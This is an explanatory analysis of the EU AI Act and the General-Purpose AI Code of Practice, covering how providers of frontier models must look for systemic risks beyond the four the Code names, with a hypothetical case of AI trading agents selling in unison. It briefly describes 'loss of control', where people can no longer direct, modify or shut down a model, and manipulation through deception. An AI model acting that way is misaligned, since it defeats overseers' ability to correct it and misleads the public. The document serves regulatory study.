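# How the EU Code of Practice recognises systemic AI risks beyond the four it names

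## Systemic risk in the AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One of its chapters covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. In July 2025 the European Commission published a three-chapter Code of Practice to help developers of these models comply with the Act. The safety and security chapter (hereafter "the Code") names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Any list made in advance will miss something, which raises the question of whether the law obliges anyone to notice a dangerous effect of AI that is not on the EU's list.

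On paper, the duty to address systemic risks extends beyond the four the Code names, with two limits. Under the Act's rules on models, it applies only to companies that develop the most advanced models and place them on the EU market ("providers"), and only to risks that fit the Act's definition of "systemic".

### Which models the rules cover

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by level of risk. The Council and the Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025).

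Under Article 3(63), such a model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many other products. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models offers a rule of thumb. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the rule has exceptions. For example, a model that performs only one narrow task can exceed the training threshold and still fall outside the definition.

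A much smaller group counts as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and the Code is written only for this group. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which roughly means that it is as capable as the best existing models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises model providers.

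Because capability is hard to test directly, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

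The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI but left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to the threshold, the duties in Article 55 or the definitions of risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives the same figure.

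It is less clear whether the threshold will last. The Commission can change it without reopening the Act, through a delegated act (secondary legislation that the Commission adopts). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

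The dispute is mostly about regulatory burden, but a higher threshold would probably also reduce the number of companies that must look for unlisted risks. Even if a model below the threshold could cause a new kind of harm, its provider has this duty only if the model matches the most advanced ones or the Commission designates it.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1) gives providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attack. Point (b) also requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether those risks stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using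 it.

Point (b) is the legal basis for any duty to identify new risks, and it contains no list. It covers "possible" risks, so a provider cannot wait for harm to happen first. It also refers to use, which means the provider must consider what customers do with the model as well as its own conduct. Even without the Code, a provider would need three definitions in Article 3 to work out which risks are "systemic".

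### Risk, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm. The Act gives no formula for combining them and no minimum for either. A very unlikely catastrophe can therefore be a serious risk, and so can a modest harm that is almost certain.

High-impact capabilities, in Article 3(64), are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so it rises whenever someone records a better result, and it specifies no particular skill or test score. In an earlier Q&A, the European Commission accepts that the set of models with systemic risk may change over time for this reason. The 10^25 threshold, by contrast, changes only when the Commission amends it, so a model can pass it and still be well behind the most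 advanced models. The provider of such a model can make this argument through the procedure for contesting classification.

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is one long sentence with three conditions in it:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, or from harm to public health, fundamental rights, safety, public security or "society as a whole", whether the harm has already happened or is only "reasonably foreseeable".
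- It must be capable of spreading "at scale across the value chain", the sequence from the model provider through the companies that build on the model to its end users.

The definition restricts the source of a harm much more than the kind of harm. The second condition refers to the market but also covers non-commercial harms, and "society as a whole" is a very broad phrase. "Reasonably foreseeable" includes harms that have not yet occurred. The main limit is the first condition, because it is hard to call a harm specific to the capabilities of the best models if older and weaker models cause it just as readily. The Code turns the three conditions into "essential characteristics" and adds six contributing ones to help with judgement.

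The recitals in the Act's preamble explain its provisions but create no duties of their own. *Recital 110* states that systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" effects such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, so its examples are not a closed list. It adds that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, can arise at any point in the model's life, and depend on conditions such as its autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

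The recital also lists risks that "international approaches" had identified by the time of drafting. These include weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control, and disinformation, which overlaps with manipulation. The list also includes harmful bias and discrimination, threats to privacy, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community, none of which became one of the Code's four risks. Legislators evidently had more than those four in mind, which supports a broad reading of Article 55, although a recital cannot make a risk systemic if it fails the conditions in Article 3(65).

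### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is voluntary. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law, but signatories do get an easier way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the full three-chapter Code is an adequate tool for this purpose. For companies that adhere to the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they do what the Code requires.

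Unlike adherence to the Code, compliance with a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) creates a legal presumption of conformity. But according to the European Parliament note, the Commission had not yet requested any such standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026. The Code remains the main practical guide to Article 55 for now.

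Companies that do not sign the Code are still bound by Article 55. They must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and model access. The Code's requirement to look for unlisted risks therefore has some influence on companies that never agreed to it, if only as a basis for comparison.

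Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the full Code. The Commission's web page lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to the page, xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The difference between 26 and 21 is hard to interpret because signatories may withdraw at any time and the Commission publishes only the names of those that agree to be named. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

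The list of signatories also does not show exactly which companies work under the safety chapter. That chapter is optional for companies that have no systemic-risk model and no plans for one, which may include several of the smaller signatories. The European Commission gives a better indication, reporting that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

### The timetable

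| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the full Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, with a grace period on enforcement until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August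 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Two routes to a systemic risk

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires signatories to identify the systemic risks stemming from each model, and it gives them two routes. Point (2) simply hands them the four specified systemic risks, which Appendix 1.4 describes as follows:

1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making them much easier for a malicious person to design or acquire.
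2. **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
3. **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
4. **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

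A signatory cannot argue that one of these four risks is not systemic. The drafters have already judged that all four are, using the Code's characteristics of systemic risk and taking international approaches into account. The signatory can still conclude, after analysis, that the risk from its particular model is acceptable.

Providers must identify any other systemic risk through point (1), which requires them to list candidate risks, analyse their characteristics and decide which are systemic. A harm that falls just outside the wording of the four named risks is therefore not automatically treated as systemic. For example, a model that misleads millions of people through ordinary error does not obviously engage in "strategic distortion".

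Once a provider identifies a risk as systemic, it must develop scenarios for how the harm could occur, analyse and estimate the risk, and determine whether it is acceptable before placing the model on the market. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must add mitigations and assess it again. None of these steps apply to a candidate risk that the provider leaves out at the start.

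## How a provider must look for further systemic risks

The search under Measure 2.1, point (1), has three lettered steps: (a) listing candidate risks, (b) analysing them and (c) deciding which are systemic.

Suppose thousands of companies let AI agents built on one model manage their cash, and during a market scare the agents all sell the same assets within minutes. This "herd selling" falls outside the four specified risks because nobody has attacked or manipulated anyone, and the companies can still switch the agents off. The provider would have to find it through point (1).

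### Compiling the list

Samwald and colleagues ask providers to list risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", so a provider that is unsure whether a risk is systemic should still list it and decide later.

The provider starts from five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole. The types can overlap, but herd selling would fit most easily under society as a whole.

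While compiling the list, the provider must take three kinds of information into account:

- Model-independent information, which is not tied to a specific model. Measure 3.1 suggests methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews, and surveys or consultations with the public.
- Information about the model and similar models. This includes post-market monitoring (what the provider learns once a model is on the market), serious incidents, and near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.
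- Relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It counts whether they send it to the provider or simply publish it.

The reference to similar models matters most before a first release, when the provider has not yet seen its own model in public use. A "similar model" can be a competitor's, and it need not be a model with systemic risk. For example, if a competitor's agents had nearly caused a sell-off, the provider would have to take that into account.

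The Code is much less clear about how thoroughly a provider must look. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information "relevant to the systemic risk", in a breadth and depth appropriate to that risk. This works once the provider has a particular risk to study, but it gives little guidance while the provider is still listing risks and does not yet know what it is looking for. The listed methods allow anything from a few web searches to a year of public consultation.

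Post-market monitoring is similarly biased towards known risks, because its main purpose is to check whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable. Some of the suggested methods, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, regular talks with affected groups and monitoring of public forums, could still reveal unexpected risks.

### The named examples

Appendix 1.1 also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. They cover:

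- major accidents, economic security, and critical sectors or infrastructure
- public mental health
- privacy and personal data, non-discrimination, and freedom of expression and information
- democratic processes and concentration of power
- false, illegal, hateful, violent or radicalising content, including non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material
- non-human welfare and the environment

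The Code uses "will" for what signatories commit to do, so a provider cannot ignore the examples altogether. But "draw upon" is weaker than "include", and a provider can presumably leave out an example that could not stem from its model. For instance, a text-only model cannot itself generate intimate images.

It is less clear whether the provider must consider every example. On a lenient reading, a provider that picked two of them and ignored the rest would still have drawn upon the list. On a stricter reading, it must consider each one and have a reason for any it leaves out.

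The stricter reading seems more logical to me because a provider cannot tell whether a risk could stem from its model without considering that risk.

Measure 10.1 also supports this reading, because it requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. Even so, the provider only has to consider each example and may still conclude that none is systemic.

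The examples do not limit the search either. Herd selling is close to economic security but is not one of the examples, and a provider that thought of it would still have to list it.

### Two recitals for doubtful cases

Two of the Code's recitals affect how strictly a provider should read these steps. Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty does not justify ignoring a serious risk. The recital applies this principle particularly to systemic risks that providers cannot yet fully assess because data is missing or poor.

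Under the recital, signatories should also extrapolate from current adoption rates and from trends in research and development when they identify risks. If few companies let agents trade today but the number doubles every year, the provider should consider what happens if the trend continues. The recital does not require providers to treat every uncertain risk as systemic.

In Recital (i), signatories recognise that they should read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This counts against the lenient reading of "draw upon". Where Appendix 1 is unclear, signatories should interpret it in good faith, using the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk.

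Those definitions can also narrow the duty, because they require a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The recital adds that signatories should follow AI Office guidance when interpreting the Code, so the AI Office could settle what "draw upon" means without redrafting the text.

### Deciding which risks are systemic

In step (b), the provider analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its list. "Nature" refers to the nine essential and contributing characteristics, which the next section explains.

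Appendix 1.3 gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 other factors, such as access to tools and the number of users. Several would apply to herd selling, including the ability to act autonomously and interactions with other AI systems. A provider could also start from each source and work out what harm it might cause. The Code does not require this, but it would be a sensible way to find risks that nobody has named.

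Step (c) is a single line that requires signatories to identify the systemic risks based on step (b). The Code gives no scoring system, and nobody outside the company has to approve the result. The provider therefore decides for itself whether to add a further risk to its list. Each added risk costs money to assess and could delay a release, so the provider has an incentive to keep the list short.

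### What happens to a further risk

Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for each systemic risk, but their number and level of detail only have to be "appropriate". For herd selling, one scenario might begin with a false news report and another with a faulty model update.

Commitment 3 then requires the provider to analyse the risk in five ways:

1. gather model-independent information about it
2. test the model
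3. model the pathways that could lead to harm
4. estimate the probability and severity of the harm
5. monitor the model after release

The estimate can be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical", so a lack of statistics does not excuse a provider from assessing a new risk. The tests must be at least state of the art, and independent external evaluators must normally run some of them. A reasonable test for herd selling might be a simulated market containing many copies of the model.

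The rules for deciding whether a further risk is acceptable are more flexible than those for the four specified risks. Normally, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. Tiers suit a risk like weapons development, where the danger grows as the model becomes more capable, better than herd selling, where the danger depends heavily on how many companies use the same model.

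Measure 4.1, point (1)(b), allows "other appropriate" criteria for a further risk if risk tiers are unsuitable. For example, the provider might accept the risk of herd selling only while its agents make less than a certain share of trades. It would have to justify the limit and include a safety margin.

This flexibility makes it easier to assess harms that do not track capability, but also to write vague criteria. The Code requires tiers to be measurable but does not require this of the alternatives. Signatories must also forecast when their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, but only for risks that have tiers.

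### Documenting the search

The provider must send the AI Office a Model Report on the model's systemic risks. Under Measure 7.3, point (1)(a), the report must describe the process for identifying risks of the five types. The provider must include this description even if it finds no systemic risk beyond the four the Code names, so a report that only lists those four would be incomplete.

However, the measure does not expressly require the provider to list the risks it rejected and give its reasons. The AI Office may have to request the provider's records under Measure 10.1 to find out why a risk such as herd selling was left out.

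The AI Office may also receive the description after the model is on the market. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. It must first send an interim report, but that only has to explain why the risks are acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape.

The public may see even less, because signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. These summaries need only describe the results at a high level.

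### What reopens the assessment

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says providers go through the full process, including risk identification, at every major deployment decision, such as a significant update to an existing model.

Outside events can reopen it too. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples include:

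- a material change in the model's capabilities, behaviour or access to tools
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- a development suggesting that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate

A signatory must also update the report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, and each update involves another full assessment. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its setup allows it to do) have not changed. That exception could matter for herd selling, which might become dangerous simply because more companies adopt an unchanged model. The provider would then have to notice the change in use and reopen the assessment for that reason.

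When a provider repeats the process, it can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate. The Code leaves the provider to judge whether an old list of candidate risks still qualifies.

### Unexpected findings from testing

Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is probably the part of the Code most likely to reveal a risk nobody had thought of. But the testing comes after risk identification, and its stated purpose is to improve understanding of "the systemic risk", meaning one the provider has already identified.

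A provider that has identified only the four specified risks must therefore do open-ended testing for each of them. It has no express duty to test the model without a particular risk in mind.

Suppose testers studying loss of control happen to notice that copies of the model all make the same trades. No rule specifically requires the provider to take this finding back to step (a). Commitment 3 says that its steps may need repeating, but those are the steps of the analysis. Measure 4.2 requires another round of identification only if the provider decides that the risks it has already identified are unacceptable or soon will be.

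There are still good arguments that the provider must act on the finding. Step (a) covers "relevant information about the model", which would include a test result. If the model is already on the market, the finding may also show that the assessment was materially inaccurate, which is a ground for reopening it. The Code's glossary defines systemic risk assessment to include risk identification, so a missing risk can make the assessment inaccurate even if the provider analysed every listed risk well.

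The glossary also says that providers can use model evaluations at every stage of assessment. A careful provider could run open-ended tests before finalising its list, which would largely solve the problem, but the Code does not require this.

The more serious gap is that no measure specifically requires testers to report their findings to whoever compiles the list. Testers with a narrow brief might record the identical trades as a curiosity and do nothing more.

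### How the duty changed during drafting

Independent experts wrote three public drafts before the final Code, and the wording on further risks became firmer over time.

| Version | What signatories do about further risks |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | They "may identify" further systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | They "commit to considering" additional risks, but another passage only invites them to do so |
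| Third draft, March 2025 | They "shall additionally select" other foreseeable risks, if specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final Code, July 2025 | They "will identify" systemic risks by compiling and analysing a list |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) also suggested three practical considerations for choosing risks: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether existing work showed how to assess it, and whether model providers could do so. These would have favoured familiar risks, since a new one is unlikely to appear in international frameworks or have an established test. The drafters left them out of the third draft because they might change over time and vary between signatories.

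The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turned the invitation into a conditional duty. However, it listed other risks for "potential consideration", and a note from the drafters referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess". The drafters also said that other laws could better address some serious risks they had considered for the mandatory list.

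Civil society groups objected to the Code's third draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional and discouraged providers from doing it. Even when a model already met the Act's threshold for systemic risk, the provider had to show that each further risk was specific to high-impact capabilities.

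CDT also disputed that other laws would fill the gap. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments, for example, apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made a related case for regulating models themselves. She compared them to car engines, which have their own safety standards whatever vehicle they are put in.

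Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models, argues in its response, *EU AI Act*, that the draft's choice of risk categories and weaker transparency requirements seemed to conflict with the aim of a future-proof Code.

CDT was right that the draft made it easy for providers to avoid selecting further risks, but "optional" is too strong, because the measure used "shall" to require signatories to select risks that met its conditions. The specificity condition also comes from Article 3(65) of the Act, so the drafters could not simply delete it. They had more freedom to decide when providers should apply it.

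Under the third draft, a provider could dismiss a risk at the outset as not specific to high-impact capabilities. The final text moved this condition to a later step. The provider must now list the risk first and then analyse it, though the result may be the same.

The final Code also changed the wording so that signatories "will draw upon" the examples, and it added public mental health and concentration of power to them. It broadened "financial system stability" to economic security. The sources of risk now include capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. The third draft made risk tiers optional for further risks, but the final text requires tiers or another suitable criterion.

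Some of the objections still apply. CDT had complained that external assessors needed to examine only the risks the provider had selected and had no duty to look for any it had left out. In the final Code, external evaluators still test the model for risks the provider has identified.

The final text also weakened the provisions on exploratory testing. Under the first draft, signatories were not to limit themselves to known risks and were to "strive to identify new risks" through work such as open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for flaws without a fixed script. The third draft still required exploratory work beyond known capabilities and effects where necessary, and called for civil society and other affected groups to take part in the testing. The final Code kept open-ended testing but tied it to risks already on the provider's list.

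## The characteristics that make a risk systemic

Appendix 1.2 of the Code lists nine characteristics that a provider uses to decide which of its candidate risks are systemic. A risk must have all three essential characteristics to be systemic in law. The six contributing characteristics guide the provider's judgement but do not bind it.

| Essential characteristic | A risk that has it | A risk that lacks it |
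|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Only the best agents can run a company's finances unsupervised, and their mistakes can bankrupt it | Models of every generation can write fake product reviews |
| Significant impact on the Union market | A sell-off by AI agents wipes out billions in savings | A model gives bad advice about an obscure board game |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Thousands of apps inherit a flaw from the model they all use | One company sets up its own chatbot badly |

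Herd selling, in which AI agents all sell the same assets during a market scare, would probably meet the conditions on market impact and spread. It is much harder to say whether herd selling is specific to high-impact capabilities, and the same is true of many other harms outside the four specified risks.

### Three readings of "specific"

Neither the Act nor the Code explains what "specific" means. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three possible readings:

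- **Category:** this kind of risk exists only in the most advanced models.
- **Level:** older models may pose the same kind of risk, but it is significantly greater in the most advanced ones.
- **Presence:** the risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have it too.

The category reading would exclude almost every risk. Hacker and colleagues point out that older models can also support cyber attacks, disinformation campaigns and bioterrorism. Taken literally, the reading would therefore disqualify some of the four risks that the Code treats as systemic, which is a good reason to reject it.

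The presence reading goes to the other extreme. Almost any serious harm from generated text could be systemic, because every language model can produce text. The paper favours a wide rule like this, partly because it could cover large-scale discrimination and false outputs, but concludes that the level reading prevails in law.

Two arguments support reading "specific" as a matter of degree. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which both come in degrees, so "specific" can sensibly refer to how large a risk is. Recital 110 also describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities, which suggests a gradual scale.

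Their strongest argument against the presence reading is that Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and training compute, which would be pointless if the ability to write text were enough. They also cite the Code's list of capabilities, which includes offensive cyber skills and weapons knowledge. This argument is weaker because the list covers possible sources of risk and also includes fairly ordinary abilities, such as using tools and handling both text and images.

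### The level reading in numbers

Suppose an older and a newer model have the same number of users. The invented figures below show two risks for each model over one year. Expected damage is probability multiplied by damage.

| Risk | Model | Probability | Damage if it happens | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herd selling | Older | 1% | €10 billion | €0.1 billion |
| Herd selling | Newer | 4% | €25 billion | €1 billion |
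| Fake reviews | Older | 90% | €2 billion | €1.8 billion |
| Fake reviews | Newer | 90% | €2.1 billion | €1.89 billion |

The risk of herd selling is ten times greater with the newer model, perhaps because its agents are good enough for companies to let them manage larger sums. On the level reading, herd selling is therefore specific to high-impact capabilities. Fake reviews do almost twice as much expected damage as herd selling, but they fail the test because that damage rises by only 5% with the newer model.

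Hacker and colleagues accept that, under the level reading, a risk that is roughly the same in older and newer models does not qualify as systemic, however high it is in absolute terms.

The assumption about users matters too. If herd selling had grown only because more companies used the newer model, the cause would be the model's reach, and it would be hard to call the risk specific to its capabilities. In practice, reach and capability are hard to separate, since companies often adopt a model because it is more capable.

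Real assessments would also be messier than this one. The Act has no formula for combining probability and severity, so a provider could reasonably give extra weight to catastrophes. Some harms, such as a loss of privacy, have no obvious monetary value.

A bigger difficulty is that the law does not specify how large the increase must be. A tenfold increase would surely qualify and a 5% increase surely would not, but it is unclear whether a 50% increase would.

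It also does not specify which older model to use for the comparison. A provider that compares its new model with last month's best will find that most risks have barely changed, while a comparison with a model from three years ago could make many risks look new. If a risk grew by 20% with each release, it would be about six times as large after ten releases, but comparing each model only with the one before it would never show a large jump. The best baseline is probably a model well behind the most advanced ones, because the Act's definition concerns what sets those models apart from the rest.

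Providers could take advantage of this vagueness. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who criticises unclear and overlapping terms in the definition, such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". The summary suggests that a provider might admit a risk is significant but argue that it is not "systemic".

Risks can also stop being specific as weaker models catch up. In a few years, cheap models might manage company finances as well as the newer model in the table. Herd selling would then no longer be specific to the best models, but it would be at least as dangerous, and many more models could cause it. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". They add that if progress levels off, it becomes unclear which models are the "most advanced".

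The four specified risks largely escape this problem, because signatories must assess them whatever weaker models can do.

### What the Commission's guidelines add

Paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) help to narrow down the three readings, although the Guidelines do not discuss them. These paragraphs are for providers whose model has passed the 10^25 threshold but who believe it poses no systemic risk.

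Under paragraph 34, a provider can make this case by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, since systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof. Under paragraph 35, the provider should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and is strongly advised to add other relevant details, such as the model's size, training techniques and expected use of tools.

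This is hard to reconcile with the presence reading. If writing text were a high-impact capability, every language model would have it, and no language model provider could succeed with the argument in paragraph 34. Hacker and colleagues are therefore right to cite these paragraphs against that reading. However, the paragraphs do not establish whether the category or the level reading is correct, because they address which models the rules cover, not how to compare a particular risk across models.

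Paragraph 40 also bears on whether to compare models with or without their safeguards. Hacker and colleagues suggest that an advanced model with near-perfect guardrails might not pose systemic risk. The Commission rejects this as a reason to exempt a model, because the risk remains and the provider must keep assessing and mitigating it.

The same logic should apply to individual risks. Otherwise, a provider could drop a risk from its assessment because its safeguards worked, and then have no duty to check that they kept working. The Code also supports this approach. Samwald and colleagues' definition of "model" for risk assessment generally includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

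Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them.

Academic work may eventually help with interpreting the Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduces a scholarly commentary on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation. The commentary launched with Chapter V, which contains Articles 51 and 55, but the definition of systemic risk is in Chapter I. Other chapters are due to follow.

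Better measurement of capabilities would solve only part of the problem. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose combining a model's results on several benchmarks into an overall score and comparing it with that of a reference model. They use principal component analysis, a statistical method, to weight the results, which cover areas such as general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. They also recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months.

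This would make it easier to tell which models are among the most advanced. The provider would still need to study separately whether a particular risk is specific to those models, because a model can improve greatly at mathematics without becoming more likely to cause herd selling.

### Should the duty cover only frontier risks?

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter wanted its systemic-risk obligations to have a narrow scope. In a statement on the web page *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these obligations. They asked the Commission to state clearly that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models at the time.

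The chairs' legal reason was that they see the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition. They also gave a practical reason, warning that the 10^25 threshold, which covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, might cover hundreds within a few years. They suggested setting clearer enforcement priorities, updating the threshold, considering measures other than compute, and giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest their classification.

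Most of these proposals would limit the number of companies with extra duties, which is separate from what risks those companies must assess. The Commission could exempt all but ten companies and still expect those ten to consider harms that older models also cause.

Hacker and colleagues want the law to define systemic risk broadly and then state separately which models the duties cover, using criteria such as training compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. They accept that there are good reasons for such limits, including sparing small companies and focusing enforcement on the most likely sources of harm.

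They object that the current definition implies that only the most advanced models can cause systemic harm. Their counterexamples are image models well behind the frontier that people have used to create fake nudes, and older AI systems in banking that fail repeatedly.

Another practical argument supports the chairs' position. If a harm is just as easy to cause with an old model that anyone can download, a leading provider may achieve little by preventing it in its own model, because people who want to cause harm will switch. This argument is strongest for deliberate misuse and much weaker when a popular product harms ordinary users, who have no reason to look for a more harmful one.

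*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) focuses on risks that arise only when a great many people use the same model. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. For example, a model that reflects American cultural norms might gradually make other societies more alike. Millions of conversations could have this effect even if each one hardly mattered and the model was not especially advanced.

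They think harms from reach are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, because reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they say such harms are almost certainly happening already, through normal use. They found that most of the obligations in the third draft of the Code could apply equally well to these risks. They also acknowledge that a test based only on reach would burden more providers and might distract from frontier risks.

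The Act is not entirely consistent about reach. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities", but the same sentence allows a model to qualify as posing systemic risk on reach alone. Under Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

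If the Commission designated a widely used model that lacks high-impact capabilities, a strict reading of the definition of systemic risk would mean that none of the model's risks were systemic. Its provider would then have extra duties but no systemic risks to assess. The legislators presumably did not intend this. One solution would be to treat an equivalent impact as a substitute for high-impact capabilities when assessing such a model's risks.

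The chairs agree with Hacker and colleagues that the current law is mainly about risks specific to the most advanced models, but they disagree about whether it should be. Hacker and colleagues seem to have the better argument on this point, because the EU could keep the number of companies small without declaring that a serious harm is not systemic.

### Significant impact on the Union market

The second essential characteristic is an impact on the market. If a model reveals the private conversations of millions of people but hardly any company loses money, whether this qualifies depends on how broadly one reads "Union market".

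On a narrow reading, only economic or commercial effects count. Hacker and colleagues suggest this reading could follow from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. The Act also has roots in product safety law. On this reading, a privacy breach would matter only if it affected the market, for instance by causing customers to abandon online services.

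The authors prefer a broader reading. The definition lists negative effects on fundamental rights as a possible cause of market impact, and protecting those rights is one of the Act's stated aims. They argue that the EU's market is a legal construction that includes fundamental rights, so a serious violation of those rights also affects the market.

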